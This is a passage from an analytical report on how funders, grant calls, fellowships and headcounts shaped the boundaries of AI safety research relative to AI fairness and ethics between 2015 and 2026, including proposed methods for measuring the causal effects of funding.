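| Part of interpretability research joins safety | From 2020 | Field-building and boundary work, through a new name and a new community | Company demand, since much of the work came from company laboratories |
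| Human feedback becomes routine | From 2022 | Technical change | Companies' need for products that follow instructions |
| Safety's share of papers nearly triples | 2023–2024 | Technical change | Earlier recruitment; public alarm in 2023 |
| Fairness moves in and out of safety | 2016–2026 | Boundary work and official decisions | None that explains movement in both directions |
| "Safety" becomes "security" in official names | 2025 | Change of government policy | Rising concern about misuse |

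Fairness is the clearest case. Organisers and officials included it in 2019, left it out in 2022, brought it back and left it out again, with different people deciding each time for different purposes. The arrival of language models was a single event, so it cannot explain these reversals.

The growth of 2023 and 2024 is the hardest to explain, because ChatGPT, the statement on extinction, the summit and the first papers by earlier recruits all came within about eighteen months. Comparing two conferences would help. Submissions to ICLR 2024 closed before the summit and submissions to NeurIPS 2024 closed after it, so a much higher share of safety papers at NeurIPS would be consistent with the summit having had an influence, though language models were also spreading in the meantime. An analyst could also look up what the people who wrote the tracker's 370 safety papers from 2024 had published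 before 2023. If most were established specialists in language processing, they probably took up safety because of the new systems. If most were newcomers who had passed through safety courses and fellowships, the field-builders deserve more of the credit.

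## Effects on funding and recruitment

Grant calls influence what researchers work on more than calls for papers do. Researchers can submit to another conference if one excludes their topic, but if a funder excludes it, they may have to drop the project or describe it in different words. Funding may therefore follow the field's existing definition of safety, or it may widen that definition to include work that funders will pay for. The wording, sums and dates of grant calls help distinguish these two effects.

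### What the funders asked for

The Future of Life Institute ran an early grant programme with money Elon Musk gave after the open letter of January 2015. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) invited work on four problems in computer science: proving that a system meets its specification, ensuring that meeting the specification has no unwanted effects, preventing manipulation by outsiders, and keeping people in control. The call also covered liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and unemployment, but not bias or discrimination. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then.

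The Future of Life Institute's call did not contain the word "safety". The institute used the word when it announced the 37 winning teams in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The teams were chosen from nearly 300 applicants and worked in fields that included law and economics, according to Business Insider's *These are the research projects Elon Musk is funding to ensure A.I*. The announcement therefore made lawyers and economists who had applied for money to make AI beneficial part of an AI safety programme.

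According to the call for proposals, a good candidate for one of these grants would generally be a poor candidate for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and vice versa. Eight years later the NSF had its own safety programme, though it had started funding fairness research earlier.

From 2019 to 2021, the NSF and Amazon invited proposals for the Fairness in Artificial Intelligence programme. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* reports that the NSF deliberately chose "fairness" over other popular themes such as "trustworthiness". In the 2021 call, the NSF asked for work on bias, transparency, explainability, accountability and accessibility. It directed proposals centred on differential privacy to its cybersecurity programme. Much of the privacy research that Silva and Oduro classed as ethics would therefore have competed for a different budget.

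Amazon paid half the cost and had no part in choosing the winners. AIwire (2019) reported that sceptics still worried about technology companies' influence on fairness guidelines. Brookings, which receives donations from both the NSF and Amazon, found no grantee with concerns about the selection. Any influence Amazon had could have come earlier, through the wording of the call for proposals. The call sought AI systems that people would readily accept, required computational innovation and asked for a computer scientist to be in charge. A sociologist who argued that courts should not use risk scores at all would have struggled to qualify.

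Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment that work with deep learning systems*, which closed in January 2022, asked applicants about their motives as well as their topics. It had four research directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful AI. Applicants also had to explain how success would make it less likely that power-seeking AI systems would deprive humanity of its influence over the future, or would help avoid certain training failures that might lead to that outcome. An interpretability researcher who only wanted better explanations for doctors would not have met this requirement, despite having a suitable topic.

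The NSF required no such argument in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), although Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, were partners in the programme. The NSF asked for systems that cope with extreme events and unfamiliar conditions, for better monitoring, and in some cases for ways to inspect a model's internal logic. It excluded protection against adversaries and work that increased safety only by improving ordinary accuracy.

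Most of the first 11 projects NSF announced concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, and only two dealt with generative AI. One of those two also included work to prevent bias and discrimination, which the call for proposals had not mentioned. Open Philanthropy gave the programme $5 million and classed the grant under risks from advanced AI. Money given because of fears about future AI thus went largely to engineers working on more familiar machines. Their methods may carry over to more capable systems, but most of the project descriptions do not discuss this.

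In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute moved in nearly the opposite direction. It wanted to broaden its remit to "systemic AI safety", according to *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defines this as research on the wider social risks of using AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models. For misinformation, the applicant guidance *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024) included helping people to trust legitimate content but excluded training a model to produce more factual answers. Another example was AI in the emergency services that reinforces society's biases.

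The institute became the AI Security Institute four months after that guidance. In Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the minister said that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". His department would deal with these elsewhere, including through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Fairness work therefore kept some public money but was no longer part of the best-known British programme. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether any plan remained to address such harms.

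Two large funding calls in 2025 returned to the behaviour of models. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed 21 areas, beginning with jailbreaks and other adversarial tests, which had not been a separate direction in its 2022 call. Open Philanthropy starred eight favourites, including ways to contain misaligned models, and set a high bar for three areas, including conceptual work on risks from powerful AI. The list included neither fairness nor privacy. The British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project focused on two questions, set out in *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from endangering collective security even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try.

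| Programme | Calls | Total | Size of each grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | About $7 million awarded | Roughly $100,000 to $1.5 million |
| Fairness in AI (Brookings) | 2019–2021 | $20 million | $600,000 to $1 million in 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy, alignment | 2021–2022 | No total in the call | Up to $1 million |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | 2023–2024 | $20 million planned | Up to $1.5 million |
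| Systemic AI safety (AI Security Institute) | 2024 | £8.5 million | Seed grants of £200,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, 21 areas | 2025 | About $40 million planned | Typically $50,000 to $5 million |
| Alignment Project, first round | 2025 | Over £27 million awarded | £50,000 to £1 million |

Seven million dollars bought more research in 2015 than it would have ten years later, and the totals mix planned funding with awards. The figures in the last row come from the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and the size of the seed grants comes from *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from C2D3, a Cambridge University research centre.

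The NSF's safety and fairness programmes offer the best comparison, because one agency ran both. The NSF announced $20 million for each, so the safety label did not bring more money there. After the final call for fairness proposals, the NSF moved fairness research into its general computer science funding, where Brookings warned it might have no budget line or consolidated report. Anyone who later adds up named programmes will therefore find safety funding more easily than fairness funding.

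Estimates of philanthropic funding also vary with the definition of AI safety research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million in 2024. Transformer gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which compiles figures from other sources, puts all philanthropic funding for the field at $110 million to $130 million in the same year. The larger figure covers more funders and probably a lot of work beyond technical research.

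### Whether money drew the boundary

A funding call can affect whether an experiment is labelled fairness or safety research. Suppose a team wants to correct a diagnostic model that was trained at one group of hospitals and makes more errors at others, especially for older patients. In 2021 the team could have applied to the NSF's fairness programme, which invited algorithms that adjust to differences between training and test data "arising from different population subgroups". In 2023 it could have proposed the same experiment to the safety programme, which listed healthcare among its settings and "safe generalization in unseen domains" among its notions of safety.

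To qualify for Open Philanthropy's 2022 call, the team would have had to connect the errors to more capable systems that pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. They would probably have been turned down for a systemic safety grant, because their project tries to fix the model. Each call therefore gives researchers a reason to emphasise one part of their work. The Alignment Project openly encouraged researchers to look for a fit, telling them to apply if they saw connections between their research and its two questions.

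Several facts suggest that funders helped draw the boundary. The Future of Life Institute published its list of topics more than a year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, which describes Open Philanthropy's contribution to those grants, called the programme an important step for a "nascent field". The NSF put safety, fairness and privacy in separate programmes, so a team that wanted to combine them had to choose a main theme. Funders also influenced how researchers measure the field, since Toner and Acharya took some of their categories from the topics of an Open Philanthropy fellowship.

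On adversarial robustness, by contrast, Open Philanthropy seems to have followed researchers, at least in its public calls. It may have supported such work earlier through individual grants. Adversarial robustness was the LessWrong tracker's largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, but Open Philanthropy's 2022 call did not make it a research direction, and the NSF excluded protection against attackers a year later. By the time Open Philanthropy put jailbreaks at the top of a call, researchers were already publishing many papers about them.

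The effect of funding on interpretability research is less clear. Open Philanthropy's call for mechanistic work closed in January 2022, and preprints on mechanistic interpretability and related methods grew more than fivefold between 2023 and 2025. This timing is consistent with an effect of funding, but Anthropic was also paying its own researchers to do such work, and researchers everywhere had more to study because of language models.

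Open Philanthropy admitted that its list of 21 areas was biased towards those its grant evaluators were familiar with. If evaluators come from the existing safety community, their list will tend to reproduce that community's idea of safety, and the grants will attract more people who share it. Funding and the field's boundary would then help to maintain each other, with neither coming first.

### What the acknowledgements show

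Published papers give some evidence of who supported them. The tracker's compilers searched the first page and the acknowledgements of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a passing mention. About 600 papers, or 26 percent, had a confirmed link to a name on the list.

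Open Philanthropy is by far the philanthropic funder acknowledged most often, in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker, and eight for the Future of Life Institute. But it supported only about 5 percent of all the safety papers, or a fifth of those with a confirmed link.

The ranking of research organisations depends on how papers are credited to them. If each paper counts only towards the organisation that appears to have led it, the training programme MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. This method favours MATS and Mila, because a fellowship counts as the lead organisation even if it appears only in the acknowledgements, whereas a company counts only if its own authors led the work. If a paper counts towards every organisation with an affiliated author, Google DeepMind has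 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

| Year | Papers with a link | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| 2020–2025 | About 445 | 1,320 | About 34% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 150 | 954 | 16% |

The author calculated the middle row from the tracker's totals. It matters because the 2019 figure is based on only nine papers and is nearly worthless by itself. The true share for that year could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20 to 85 percent. The fall from about a third to about a sixth is based on far more papers.

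All these shares are lower bounds, because the search finds only organisations on the list, affiliations on the first page and names in the first part of the acknowledgements. It can miss a mentor thanked in an appendix, for example. If the list leaves out newer organisations, that would also make the share appear to fall. But missed links could explain the whole decline only if the search missed about half of the links in 2026 while finding nearly all the earlier ones, which seems unlikely.

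Between 2019 and 2026, the number of papers with a visible link to dedicated AI safety organisations grew 30-fold, from 5 to 150. The number without one grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804, so most of the growth came from papers with no such link. This fits the view that existing machine-learning researchers moved into safety because of language models, and it counts against the idea that specialist funders paid for most of the increase.

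Training programmes and funders may still have contributed indirectly to the unlinked papers. Someone who trained at MATS in 2022 and joined a university in 2024 would have no reason to thank the programme in a 2026 paper. A doctoral student might choose a safety topic because a friend's fellowship made it look like a career. Neither case would appear in the acknowledgements. University salaries, government grants or companies that the list does not include may also have funded these papers.

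The compilers conclude that the field should concentrate on making existing researchers' work better and more useful, instead of only adding researchers. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, funded them and would not obviously benefit from a recommendation to worry less about recruitment.

### Where newcomers learn what counts

Fellowships show how funders describe safety to people who have not yet chosen a subject. Open Philanthropy funded doctoral students in machine learning and judged them partly on their interest in making AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" central to their research. In 2019, it chose eight from more than 175 applicants and gave them about $2.3 million over five years. In 2021, it chose five from more than 397, according to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists 11 more fellows for 2022.

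The number of applicants more than doubled between 2019 and 2021 while the number of places fell, so a shortage of interested students did not limit this programme. The programme's effect is hard to judge because its selection rule favoured students who already cared about long-term risks, many of whom would presumably have studied them anyway.

The Future of Life Institute now recruits for a narrower range of research than its first grants covered. Economists who studied unemployment could apply for those grants in 2015, but the main doctoral fellowship it has offered since then is only for research on "AI existential safety", meaning the prevention of catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. The institute's *Fellowships* states that it will take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses its programmes.

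OpenAI's 2026 fellowship for outside researchers covers subjects including robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and the prevention of misuse, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). It is broader in that it counts privacy as AI safety, whereas the NSF had directed some privacy research to cybersecurity. Someone who studies privacy could therefore enter AI safety through the fellowship.

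Newcomers to policy work learn an even wider definition. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships that year. Its alumni joined employers including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute. GovAI's researchers studied biological weapons and companies' safety policies, but also AI's effects on employment and the cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates. GovAI calls this work AI governance, and most of it would fall outside ETO's definition of AI safety.

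Courses probably reach more people than fellowships do. The EA Crux Project reports that 37 percent of BlueDot's 2022 participants now work full time in AI safety. Even if the figure is right, it does not show that the course led them to those jobs, because there is no comparison group and people who spend their evenings studying AI safety are already more likely than others to look for a job in it.

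Syllabuses and job advertisements could show how the boundary moved for beginners. An analyst could compare a course's reading lists from different years to see which concerns from the calls for papers each one covered. If fairness or adversarial attacks appeared in a syllabus before they appeared in grant calls, teachers would have led the change. Job advertisements could show whether employers used "safety" for work they had earlier called "trust", "ethics" or "security". No published study appears to have analysed either source in this way over the whole period.

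### Counting the people

A headcount from September 2025 put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. For 2022, the same compiler had estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in the other group. The technical group roughly doubled in three years and the other grew fivefold, although the two counts do not cover exactly the same organisations.

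The count covers people at organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it. The compiler found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many staff worked on safety. The count leaves out people outside these organisations, such as a university researcher who spends half the week on alignment. It put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10 people, but one academic there thought the right number was about 18 and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing from the count.

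Other errors make the total too high. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It also includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them should count.

The list's 489 non-technical people also include 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, both of which study AI's present effects on society. Whether such work belongs to AI safety is disputed, but the list includes it without discussion. Part of the growth it shows in AI safety therefore consists of people whom others would count under AI ethics.

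There appears to be no comparable headcount for AI ethics. The closest substitute is Roytburg and Miller's conference dataset, with 9,634 authors who wrote only safety papers and 7,264 who wrote only ethics papers. These figures suggest that the two fields are of similar size, but they include anyone who wrote a single paper, so they are a poor measure of how many people made a career in either field. Estimates also depend heavily on who is counted, since the dataset has about sixteen times as many safety authors as the headcount has full-time technical workers.

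Nobody can say whether people who went into AI safety would otherwise have worked on ethics, because there is no count of ethics researchers over several years. Silva and Oduro found that the number of ethics papers kept growing, which makes a large loss of researchers unlikely, but a smaller loss among new doctoral students is still possible.

### Separating cause from effect

A rise in safety research after a grant call could mean that the money changed what people studied, that the funder noticed a subject that was already growing, or that the same new technology attracted both the funder and the researchers. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing researchers affected by the call with similar researchers who were not.

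The NSF's safety programme offers a good opportunity because its boundary was explicit. It published its call on 27 February 2023. Coping with natural changes in data was eligible, while withstanding an attacker was not. An analyst could count papers on both subjects before and after that date. Only institutions in the United States could apply, so European researchers provide a second comparison:

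effect = (eligible growth − ineligible growth in the US) − (the same difference in Europe)

Suppose that American papers on natural changes, the eligible work, rose from 100 to 160, while those on attacks rose from 100 to 140. Eligible work grew by 20 more papers than work on attacks. If the European figures rose from 100 to 150 and from 100 to 140, the difference was 10 papers in Europe, which did not have the programme. The estimated effect of the call would then be 20 − 10 = 10 papers.

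The European comparison is essential because ChatGPT had come out three months before the call and made attacks on language models a popular subject everywhere. Without the comparison, the surge in research on jailbreaks could hide a real effect of the grants. The method still assumes that the two subjects would otherwise have grown in the same proportion on both sides of the Atlantic.

The programme may also be too small for this test to detect its effect. The NSF expected to make about 18 awards. If each produced ten papers over four years, the total would be about 45 papers a year, compared with 3,813 AI safety preprints in 2025. An increase of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

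Tracking individual applicants would be a more sensitive way to measure the effect of funding. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, from which AI Security Institute staff shortlisted 101 and chose 60. If the funded researchers later published much more on alignment than the 41 unfunded finalists, the funding probably contributed. The best comparison would be between applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off, since they should be most alike.

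Even the full shortlist is small. By the author's calculation, if half of the unfunded finalists stayed in the field, comparing 60 people with 41 would reliably detect only an effect of about 28 percentage points or more. To detect smaller effects, several funders would need to combine their records. Open Philanthropy's fellowship had more than 390 unsuccessful applicants in 2021 alone. The Future of Life Institute turned down about 260 teams in 2015, and enough time has passed to see what became of them.

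Such a study should also compare applicants' references and co-authors before and after the funding decision, since a grant could increase the number of safety papers merely by changing how people describe their work.

The last dedicated fairness awards lasted up to three years, so the money should have run out by about 2025. If former grantees published fewer fairness papers after that, and other researchers did not show a similar drop, this would suggest that the grantees had depended on the awards. Silva and Oduro's data end in 2025, too early to show this, and the NSF's general budget may have replaced some of the grants.

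Nobody appears to have published any of these tests for AI safety. The closest substitute is the tracker's acknowledgements, which list who received support but don't show what those people would have done without it. Outsiders could already compare eligible and ineligible topics using public records. Comparing applicants would require funders to share their lists of rejected proposals, perhaps in confidence. The next chance to run such a test may be some time away. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026, but according to the project's website, a similar programme that year is unlikely.
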